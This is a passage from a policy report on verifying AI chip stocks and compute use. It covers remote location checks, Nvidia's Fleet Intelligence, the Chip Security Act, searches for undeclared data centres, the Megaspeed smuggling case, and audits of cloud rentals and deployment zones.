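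The verifier cannot simply add the 200,000 chips that inspectors counted at eight sites to the chips that replied, because some may be in both groups. If all the inspected chips also replied, monitored coverage stays at 62.5 per cent. If they include all 150,000 of the declared chips that did not reply, coverage rises to 500,000 ÷ 560,000, or 89 per cent. Matching serial numbers would show how many chips were counted twice.

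The verifier also cannot treat the chips that reply as a random sample of the whole stock, because the operator can choose which chips to connect and will connect the ones that are in the right place. The 350,000 replies therefore provide almost no evidence about the remaining 210,000 chips.

The period before a chip is first connected, when it can't reply to location checks, matters most for export controls. Transformer reports that investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, when Avellar and Grunewald expect delay-based checks to be unable to locate chips. If every exported chip had to reply from its approved country within, say, 90 days of delivery, a diverted shipment would show up as a group of serial numbers with no replies, as would a warehouse full of dummy servers. Construction delays would produce the same pattern, so a missed deadline should lead to questions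 and perhaps an inspection rather than a penalty.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has the largest scheme of this kind. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia describes the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that its own staff will continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

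Nvidia introduced the software as an optional service in 2025, so the requirement is a considerable change. It would presumably apply to Megaspeed, the Singaporean provider with some 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for. But the announcement doesn't extend it to American cloud companies with data centres abroad, or to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalty for customers who don't comply.

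Current coverage is also small. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China, counting each Blackwell package once. A fleet of 100,000 chips is about 1.4 per cent of that total, and Nvidia has sold many more since.

Nvidia has explained how the software works in a technical post. The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data on temperature, power, errors and use to a service that Nvidia runs. The agent can read the server's settings but not change them. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects. Once a day, or on demand, the service also checks signed evidence from each GPU to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware.

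The post says that customers can view their GPUs by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location, but it does not describe measuring location by network delay. Nvidia's two statements leave open whether the location in an audit report would come from that enrolment or from timed replies, as in the software that Reuters described. The difference matters greatly to BIS, because timed replies would give it an independent check, whereas enrolment would give it another declaration by the customer.

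Fleet Intelligence's attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The software can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but cannot confirm those chips' identity cryptographically. If the invented party enrolled all 500,000 of its H100s today, none would have a confirmed identity. The H100 demonstration suggests that the limit is in the product rather than the chip, so Nvidia may be able to remove it.

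### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of check. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a 180-day deadline for putting it into effect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses. The mechanism must make it possible, as far as practicable, to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. It may consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic audits at the approved destination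 would qualify.

The committee's text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several options, including timed replies. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill makes neither tracking technology nor remote shutdown compulsory, and that the department could waive some rules if they threatened American competitiveness. Supporters often describe the bill more strictly, as requiring location verification, and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats that description from a congressional press release.

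Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. This is a serious weakness, because a daily timed reply and a yearly visit by appointment could both satisfy the same clause, although the daily reply would be far harder to prepare for.

In June, Huizenga, the House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have the department start assessing possible mechanisms on the day the law takes effect. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed approved adding the act to the final defence package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the text had changed little. Eastland describes the requirement as a location-tracking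 or inventory-monitoring mechanism. Congress had not released or passed the package by then, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### Security and customer trust

Chipmakers have resisted the bill partly by arguing that the technology might not work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The November announcement makes his account easier to believe, but a feasible tool may still be unreliable against a determined smuggler.

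Critics object on cybersecurity grounds that any feature that lets outsiders query a chip may also let attackers in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposed act with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. The chip's backers said it was secure, but a researcher found a major flaw in 1994, and it never came into wide use. Nvidia similarly argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)).

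Supporters reply that a timed check needs neither. The chip signs a random number, which reveals its identity and rough distance but not the customer's data. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that the processors already contain the necessary key. The reply answers the comparison with Clipper fairly well, because Clipper was designed to expose the contents of messages. It answers general security concerns less well, because new firmware can contain mistakes and a central record of where the world's AI chips are would be a valuable target for spies.

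Customers may also worry that a later law could add a way to disable chips. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and critics of the bill fear that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers such as Huawei. Disabling a chip is a separate function from locating it, and the bill would not require it. But buyers have some reason for concern, because O'Gara and colleagues, who favour location mechanisms, mention deactivating chips that turn up in export-controlled countries as a possible use of location data.

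The supporters' best reply on trust is that honest buyers could gain from being checked. If officials could tell that chips were still in Malaysia, they would have less reason to restrict sales to the whole country. O'Gara and colleagues make this argument, and an earlier draft of the bill filed with the House Rules Committee raises the possibility of larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Whether buyers believe it depends on the US government relaxing its controls in return, which the parts of the bill made public so far do not appear to guarantee.

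Under a treaty, both sides would have to accept the measurements. China would be very unlikely to rely on an American company's servers to check whether its chips were in place, and the United States would distrust landmarks that China controlled. The two sides would need landmarks that both had examined, and Chinese chipmakers would have to build signing keys into their chips that American inspectors could test.

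## Searching for undeclared data centres

The hypothetical party has not accounted for 60,000 chips. Inspecting its 20 declared sites more closely would not find them if they are elsewhere, and remote checks do not work on chips that their owner never enrolled. If the innocent explanations fail, the verifier has to look for undeclared buildings.

Some search methods can find a site that nobody suspected, while others can only confirm a suspicion about a particular building. Satellites and some other methods of observation need no permission from the observed state, and arms-control negotiators call these *national technical means*. Most other methods depend on a government, company or individual willing to provide information.

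| Method | What it detects | Access needed | What looks similar | Finds or confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large cooling equipment | None | Data centres without AI chips, factories | Finds large sites, confirms others |
| Thermal images | Waste heat | None | Any building that gives off a lot of heat | Mostly confirms |
| Aerial photographs | Cooling equipment, in finer detail | Permission to fly over | The same buildings as for satellites | Mostly confirms |
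| Electricity records | A large, steady load | The utility's cooperation | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, cold stores | Finds candidates |
| Equipment purchases | Orders for chips, switches and chillers | Sellers' and customs records | Orders for ordinary data centres and hospitals | Finds buyers, sometimes addresses |
| Financial and company records | Loans, permits, tenders | Public filings, or a bank's cooperation | Plans that nobody carried out | Either |
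| Signals intelligence | Network traffic and messages | Interception | Ordinary business traffic | Mostly confirms |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Sensors near the building | Other heavy machinery | Confirms |
| Whistleblowers | What staff and suppliers know | A safe way to report | Mistaken or malicious reports | Either |

### Images from above

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment is what most distinguishes it from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but would need an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A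 row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough for an analyst to notice.

The evidence that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise them. In its test, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The test is also weaker evidence about small sites than about large ones, because a program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in 16.

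A search of a whole country also depends on how often the program mistakes an ordinary building for a data centre. If a country had 500,000 buildings of a suitable size and the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to rule out 500 buildings by other means. Even a correct match shows only that a building is a data centre, not that it contains AI chips.

Researchers have used satellites more to confirm data centres than to find them. Epoch AI, whose catalogue covers 15 per cent of the world's stock, found candidate sites through public sources and earlier research, then checked the details using permits, company documents and satellite images.

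Thermal images show heat directly, but their usefulness depends on the sensor's resolution. The Landsat-8 satellite has a thermal resolution of 100 metres (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*), so a building of 2,000 square metres fills about a fifth of one pixel. The commercial satellite HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 metres and works day and night. The same building would cover about 160 of its pixels, which should be enough to show that the building is unusually warm, but not that it is a data centre, because foundries and large bakeries are warm too. Thermal images are probably most useful for checking whether a building that already looks suspicious is in operation.

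Aircraft and drones can take angled photographs that show details a few centimetres across, which may help identify equipment that looks ambiguous from orbit. However, a state can refuse to let them fly over its territory, and states are the actors most capable of running a large hidden site.

Teague and colleagues mainly consider whether a state could evade a treaty by putting a data centre on the seabed. They find that an underwater training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only for a well-resourced state that accepts high costs and long delays, because large clusters need frequent hands-on repairs. The best time to detect such a data centre is during construction and maintenance, when satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the few vessels able to lay the power cables.

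### Electricity, signals and vibration

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity during the day than at night, but a data centre's use hardly varies, so a utility could search its records for large, steady loads. A small building with 10,000 H100s would also use about 5 kilowatts per square metre of floor, far more than a shop or an office.

Other customers also have steady loads, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cold stores. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match because they are also full of processors that run all day. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. If all of the hypothetical party's missing chips were at one site, that site would need about 60 megawatts and would look much like an ordinary mine in a utility's records.

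Electricity records are more useful when combined with images, because the two methods rely on different signs. For example, a building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 megawatts is worth inspecting. But the verifier would need the utility's cooperation, and in many countries the state owns the utility. The records also omit any power that the utility didn't supply.

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, is of limited use for finding undeclared data centres. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but this traffic stays on the network inside the building. External traffic consists of occasional downloads of data and software and copies of the model, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe as a weak signal at best. They consider only patterns of network traffic. Intercepted messages between managers or suppliers could reveal much more, whatever the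 size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which six include satellites and only two include cyber or signals intelligence.

Ground sensors can detect vibration from compressors and fans, as well as noise and electromagnetic emissions. They have to be close to the building, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion about a particular site but not to search a whole country. They may be most useful for underground sites, where images from above show little.

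### Why the search fails first as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement that will fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. They compare it with two other tasks, stopping operators from misusing monitored chips and making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites. Both work chip by chip, so a lower threshold, which brings in more chips and operators, makes them more expensive but not impossible. Tracking new chips could eventually fail if someone built a covert chip factory, but the factory would probably be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centres that mattered at the same threshold.

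Searching for hidden sites, by contrast, depends on recognising the building. Smaller sites have fewer distinguishing features and resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings.

| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Data centres above this power, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
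| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between the figures for 10 MW and 0.1 MW |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 report by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Their range for sites above 10 megawatts is a 70 per cent confidence interval. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this range is probably too low because it misses many Chinese and corporate facilities. Construction since 2023 must have raised the true number further. The counts include only known data centres, and a hidden site of 0.1 megawatts would resemble millions of other commercial customers.

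Suppose the invented party's territory contains a tenth of the world's data centres, based on the 2023 figures. It would then have between 34 and 133 data centres above 10 megawatts, including its 20 declared sites, which would leave at most 113 to check. A team that visited one every working day could finish in under six months. If the threshold were lowered to 0.1 megawatts, there would be 1,000 to 3,000 data centres, and the same team would need four to 12 years.

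Whether satellites could find the 60,000 missing chips depends on how many sites hold them. A single site with all the chips would draw 60 megawatts, well above the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. If the chips were split among sixty sites, each would have 1,000 chips and draw 1 megawatt, and its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's. Finding one of those sites would prove that the party's declaration was incomplete, but it would account for only 1,000 of the missing chips.

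The size of the gap is uncertain. The bottom of its 95 per cent interval is 11,000 chips, which would draw only about 11 megawatts even if they were all at one site. Sites under the 10-megawatt limit will also be able to do more computation each year, because newer chips do more with the same power.

All of this assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A single site with 60,000 chips falls within the range, so a satellite search that found nothing would make such a site less likely but would not rule it out.

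Koopmanschap and Barten's argument is convincing for methods that look at buildings, but their claim about what fails first depends on comparing current hidden-site detection with a chip-tracking system that states have fully implemented. No such system exists, and Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling to China suggest that the tracking of new chips has already failed on a large scale under today's export controls. Under a well-run treaty, the search for hidden sites might be the first part to fail. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten do not recommend concentrating research on it, because progress may be easier on the other tasks.

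### Purchases, permits and plans

Building size may matter less than it seems, because a hidden site still needs hardware. Sixty thousand H100s fill 7,500 eight-chip servers, which together weigh more than 750 tonnes. At $30,000 each, the chips cost $1.8 billion. Someone has to order, ship, insure and pay for this hardware, whether it goes into one building or sixty.

Koopmanschap and Barten accept much of this. If states tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites only at the start of an agreement, because no more chips could reach those sites afterwards. Any chips hidden at the start would also become a smaller share of the total. If the invented party's stock doubled every nine months, as world sales have, 60,000 chips would fall from 11 per cent of it to about 3 per cent in 18 months. But the compute needed for a dangerous capability may also fall, so the hidden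 chips could become more dangerous even as their share shrank.

Purchases of other equipment can also provide leads. Teague and colleagues cite a design for a cluster of 8,192 GPUs that uses 292 network switches. At that ratio, 60,000 chips at one site would need more than 2,100 switches. An order that large from a company with no known data centre would be a good reason to ask questions. Orders for cooling equipment are less revealing for small sites, because hospitals and hotels buy the same chillers.

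Purchase records usually identify the buyer, who may be a reseller, rather than the building where the equipment ended up. Permits, tenders and company filings are more likely to include an address. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that used such documents to find planned AI data centres in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Local governments there had approved 39 data-centre projects in the last quarter of 2024. By June 2025, at least seven of them were under construction or had won tenders to provide AI computing. The companies planned to install about 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, which they could not legally buy, and to put about 70 per cent of the computing power in one compound. If that compound also held 70 per cent of the chips, it would need about 80 megawatts, making it easily large enough for satellites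 to monitor.

The documents revealed where to look but did not show that any chips had arrived. Nvidia replied that asking about restricted GPUs online is not the same as building a working data centre. Plans may also be exaggerated to attract investment or official support. A verifier would need evidence of deliveries, images of the finished buildings or serial numbers to know how many of the 115,000 chips existed.

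### Megaspeed and the Shanghai rack

The case of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider with some 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for, shows how investigators can combine these records with site visits. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming company 7Road set up an offshore unit in Singapore. Drawing on a New York Times investigation, it puts Megaspeed's spending on Nvidia processors at roughly $2 billion. Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

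US authorities opened an investigation into possible export violations in 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) describes what followed, citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month.

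Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's teams had also visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia*. But some of the computers were still in boxes, where they often stay for weeks or months before installation. Huang testified that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

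Huang had sounded more certain in October, when he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one", according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*. Both statements could be true if "deployments" meant only installed chips, but a count that leaves out unopened boxes cannot establish that every chip is present. By October, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 16 months.

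Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*, the company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out several on-site inspections over six months and found no violations. If so, the inspections are evidence about the places inspectors visited, but they provide little evidence about chips that may be elsewhere.

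Megaspeed's purchases can also be checked against its electricity supply. Bridge Data Centres, its landlord at a site in Malaysia, ended the contract after the US investigation began. The landlord gave 68.4 megawatts of Megaspeed's capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. At one kilowatt per chip, that could power about 68,000 H100s, half the number of GPUs that Megaspeed reportedly imported. Megaspeed may have leased space at other sites, so the difference does not show that chips were missing. An investigator could ask for all its leases and compare their total capacity with the imports.

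On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies goods covered by US export controls, and officials will refuse applications by default. The department cited the risk of advanced chips reaching unauthorised users, a lower standard than proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any.

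Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the US listing of Megaspeed will barely affect purchases of Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and the listing lacks a designation that would extend it to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate US rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the presumption of refusal should still apply to them.

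Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia hardware was in a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The Straits Times carried the report as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Huang is a former Megaspeed executive. Bloomberg found the hardware through a lender's filings, which included a serial number for equipment that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. Reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Taiwan's Gigabyte and gave a model name that matched a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Sending such a rack to China requires a US licence.

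The reporters then asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, so it remains unclear how the rack reached Shanghai. A verifier with a legal right to see sellers' records could have continued the investigation.

Megaspeed has two known connections with the site. In 2024, it used a picture of the planned Yangtze River Delta Project when describing its largest data centre to investors, without naming the country that data centre was in. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and describes the relationship as ordinary commercial cooperation. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent Nvidia hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

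Other records point to more restricted chips at the site. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, told a lender that it had one server with Blackwell chips and 32 with H200s there. It did not give serial numbers, so these servers are harder to trace. Customs records show that Kezhan received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The paperwork described the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, which implies a shipment of about 42 units. That price is far too high for a storage chassis but within the range for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips. The mismatch is good evidence that the description was wrong, though it does not identify the chips inside.

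Bloomberg also compared the site's planned computing power with its planned energy use, and concluded that Chinese chips would have great difficulty achieving that ratio. A construction plan can therefore suggest which chips are intended for a site before they arrive. However, the filings identify only a few hundred chips, with 72 in the rack and, at eight per server, 256 in the 32 H200 servers. Local media describe the site as designed for up to 800,000 servers. The filings cover only equipment that borrowers offered as collateral, so the total number of chips could be much larger.

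The building was never secret, and a satellite could have shown that it was a data centre, but not whether a rack inside was Nvidia's or Huawei's. The loan filing identified a single rack with 72 chips, far too few for a satellite search to detect. The case therefore supports the argument that investigators can find chips without relying on the size of the building. It is weaker evidence that they can do so reliably, because the discovery depended on a borrower pledging the rack, a lender recording its serial number and Chinese authorities making the filing accessible.

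### Employees, suppliers and other insiders

People who build, supply or work at a site may know what is inside even when it looks ordinary from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Five include whistleblower protections, four include intelligence from human sources or interviews, and two include monitoring where AI researchers work.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect less information from small sites because they employ fewer people. This is true of each site, but a party that spread 60,000 chips over sixty buildings would still need electricians, technicians and delivery drivers for all of them. It might employ more people in total than a single large site would, and any of them could talk. However, each would know less. A technician at a site with 1,000 chips would see an ordinary small data centre and might have no reason to suspect anything.

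Such a technician could recognise an undeclared site only by learning that its address was not in the declaration. Publishing the declared addresses would solve this, but governments are likely to object that it would reveal sensitive locations. Instead, an inspectorate could let people submit an address confidentially and do the check for them. It would still have to protect these informants from retaliation, which would be hardest in a state that was deliberately breaking the agreement.

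Insiders can also underestimate how much smuggling takes place. Bloomberg asked people familiar with US investigations and with China's black market about the plans for Xinjiang, and they doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000 advanced processors. US officials estimated at the time that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, RCR Wireless reports. The low end of Epoch AI's later estimate, for the end of 2025, was 290,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates use different dates and units, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold, so if Epoch AI is even roughly right, people close to the trade had missed most of the smuggled chips.

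A verifier looking for the invented party's 60,000 chips should therefore not be reassured just because no insider has come forward. It could ask sellers for the serial numbers of all the chips they delivered, then remove those the party declared or can document as retired or re-exported. Repair firms, insurers and lenders could watch for the remaining numbers. A match in a warranty claim or loan filing could lead the verifier to an address, even if the building there held only 1,000 of the 60,000 chips.

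## Checking who uses the compute and where models are run

A chip can stay at its declared address for years while a customer in another country uses it over the internet. Serial numbers, seals and timed replies would confirm that the chip was in place, but none would identify the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to Chinese companies' apparent freedom to rent chips they could not buy, which led operators to build data centres in neighbouring countries. Companies that could rent chips did not need to smuggle them, though some of the imported chips were probably smuggled on to China.

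### Who sees what in a rental chain

Suppose a property company owns the building at Site 7 and leases a hall to a firm that owns 1,000 H100s. The firm rents 400 of them to a cloud reseller, which sells time on them to a developer in another country. The table shows what each party would typically know, although contracts vary.

| Party | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Its tenant, the power used, who enters | Chip models and serial numbers, the tenant's customers |
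| Server owner | Serial numbers, which servers each direct customer has and when | The reseller's customers, what they run |
| Cloud reseller | Account names, payments, hours used, login addresses | Who ultimately controls an account, which building the chips are in |
| Final user | What it ran and for whom | Which physical chip did the work, and where |

A landlord that leases capacity by the megawatt may have no list of chips. The final user knows the most about the work being run but has the least information about the machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes tenants who receive a model name, a region and a price but cannot inspect the hardware. Login addresses are weak evidence of where a user is, because anyone can connect through a server in another country.

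A verifier therefore has to combine the parties' records. The server owner's log might show that the reseller had 50 particular servers from March to June, and the reseller's accounts would show who used them. If the reseller refuses to cooperate, the verifier can identify the reseller but not the users. According to National Law Review, the November rule on remote access counts compute that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary, so an operator cannot safely treat a reseller as the final user.

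### Identifying the customer

Avellar and Grunewald propose a fuller customer check for high-risk sales. They wrote before the November rule and mainly had chip exporters in mind, but a cloud provider could run the same check on its tenants. It would collect the customer's legal name, registration number, address, directors, intended use and the location of the computers. It would record every parent company and the people who ultimately own the customer, with their percentage shares. It would then check these names against the Entity List and other US lists of restricted companies and people.

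A newly registered shell company will not be on any list, so the ownership search matters more than the list search. Commercial platforms can automate the ownership search by tracing owners through company filings. Their results depend on the quality of their data, though, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that the platforms may miss a sophisticated buyer behind a complex corporate structure. The check also takes place before the sale, so a customer that passes can later acquire a new parent company or lend its account to someone else without anyone repeating the search.

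The provider can also check whether the customer's business explains the compute it wants. For example, it could question a biology laboratory that rents far more than its peers. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as having low effectiveness, because a determined buyer can set up a front company that would plausibly need a lot of compute, such as an AI start-up.

Someone also has to confirm that providers are checking their customers. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, accredited auditors or screening platforms would produce a report on each customer above a set size, and BIS would compare the reports with export licences and shipment records to find large buyers with no report. Rentals leave no shipment record, so for cloud customers BIS would need billing records, which come from the provider itself.

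### Auditing the compute that each customer receives

Customer checks establish who holds an account but not how much it uses. For that, Avellar and Grunewald propose *compute provisioning audits*, in which a cloud provider reports each customer's total computation twice a year, with logs and bills as evidence:

computation = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

For a customer that used 700 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed:

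990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ × 700 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Utilisation is the least certain input to this calculation. A provider that cannot measure it can assume a standard value or infer one from power use. If the provider assumed 40 per cent but the customer ran the chips at 60 per cent, the customer would have done 50 per cent more work than calculated.

Auditors can check the total more easily than any one customer's share. Site 7's 25,000 chips provide 18 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If customers' bills, the operator's own jobs and recorded idle time add up to 15 million, the other 3 million are unexplained, which is equivalent to about 4,167 chips running all month for an unrecorded customer. The operator could hide this work by recording it as idle time, but busy chips draw much more power than idle ones, so an independent electricity meter would help expose the false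 entry.

To catch customers that split their work among several providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest an information-sharing platform like those banks use against fraud. Competing cloud companies would presumably be reluctant to share customer lists with each other, so it may be easier for each to report to a regulator that matches the records.

### Adding up one parent's rentals

The audit formula measures total work, whereas the November rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP applies to capacity. To apply the threshold, a verifier must know which chips each customer had at the same time and which customers should be counted as one.

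Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai has three subsidiaries, each renting H100s at one of the invented party's sites. An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840.

| Subsidiary | Site | Rented from | H100s | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | The operator | 300 | 4.75 million |
| Malaysia | 8 | A reseller | 280 | 4.44 million |
| Ireland | 9 | The operator | 240 | 3.80 million |
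| **Total** | | | **820** | **12.99 million** |

Each rental is well below the threshold, but their total exceeds it. This assumes that a parent's rentals count together and that the three sites are linked. National Law Review interprets "linked" as sharing computing resources or workloads.

The verifier needs four kinds of record, and the total could fall below the threshold if any of them is missing:

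- **Ownership records**, such as company registry filings and shareholder lists. Without them, the subsidiaries look like three unrelated customers.
- **The reseller's customer contracts.** If the operator knows only the reseller's name, it can attribute just 540 chips to the parent, or 8.55 million TPP.
- **Allocation logs** with chip models, quantities, and start and end times. If the Irish subsidiary's rental ended before the other two began, the parent never had more than 580 chips at once, or 9.19 million TPP.
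- **Network and job records** that show whether the sites share work. If Site 9 runs separately, the linked total is again 9.19 million.

The job records may be the hardest to obtain. An operator knows about the cables it has laid between its sites, but a customer can also split a job across those sites over the ordinary internet. This would be slow for training a large model but might suit other work, such as generating training data.

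Ownership is rarely as simple as in the example. If the Shanghai company held 40 per cent of a fourth tenant, it might control that tenant without counting as its ultimate parent. A verifier should probably record such a tenant separately and calculate the total both with and without it.

### What a deployment zone covers

A *deployment zone* is the set of places where a rule, licence or contract allows a model to be run or offered. Restricting where a model runs is different from restricting where it is offered. A provider could run a model only in Germany and sell access to users in 100 countries, or run it in 20 countries and accept accounts from only one.

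Cloud providers have a commercial reason to move requests between regions. When servers in one region are busy, software called a load balancer can send a request to another region that has the same model and spare chips. Customers can usually limit this by choosing a narrower service. A regional service keeps the work in one named region, a second kind allows movement within a larger area such as the European Union, and a global service may use any region. Microsoft offered all three for OpenAI's models in 2025 and called the middle option a "data zone".

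Contracts on location often distinguish between storing data and processing it. A promise to store a customer's data in France need not prevent the provider from processing the customer's query on a server in Sweden. The verifier should establish which activity the commitment covers, whether it has exceptions for emergencies or technical support, and whether the provider may change the list of regions without the customer's consent. A declaration that names only a "European zone" is too vague to check. It should list the permitted sites and, because providers revise their terms, give the date and wording of the commitment.

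An outsider can test a restriction on who may use a model by trying to open an account from a barred country. If the attempt succeeds, the restriction has failed at least once, but a refusal doesn't rule out other ways of getting access. Testing where the provider runs the model is much harder.

### GeoFINDR and the location of a rented machine

A customer that rents a *virtual machine* (a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer) can run its own location test from inside it. Ider and Laurent (2025) describe a program they built for this in *GeoFINDR*. They assume that the cloud provider controls all of its own hardware and may lie about the location.

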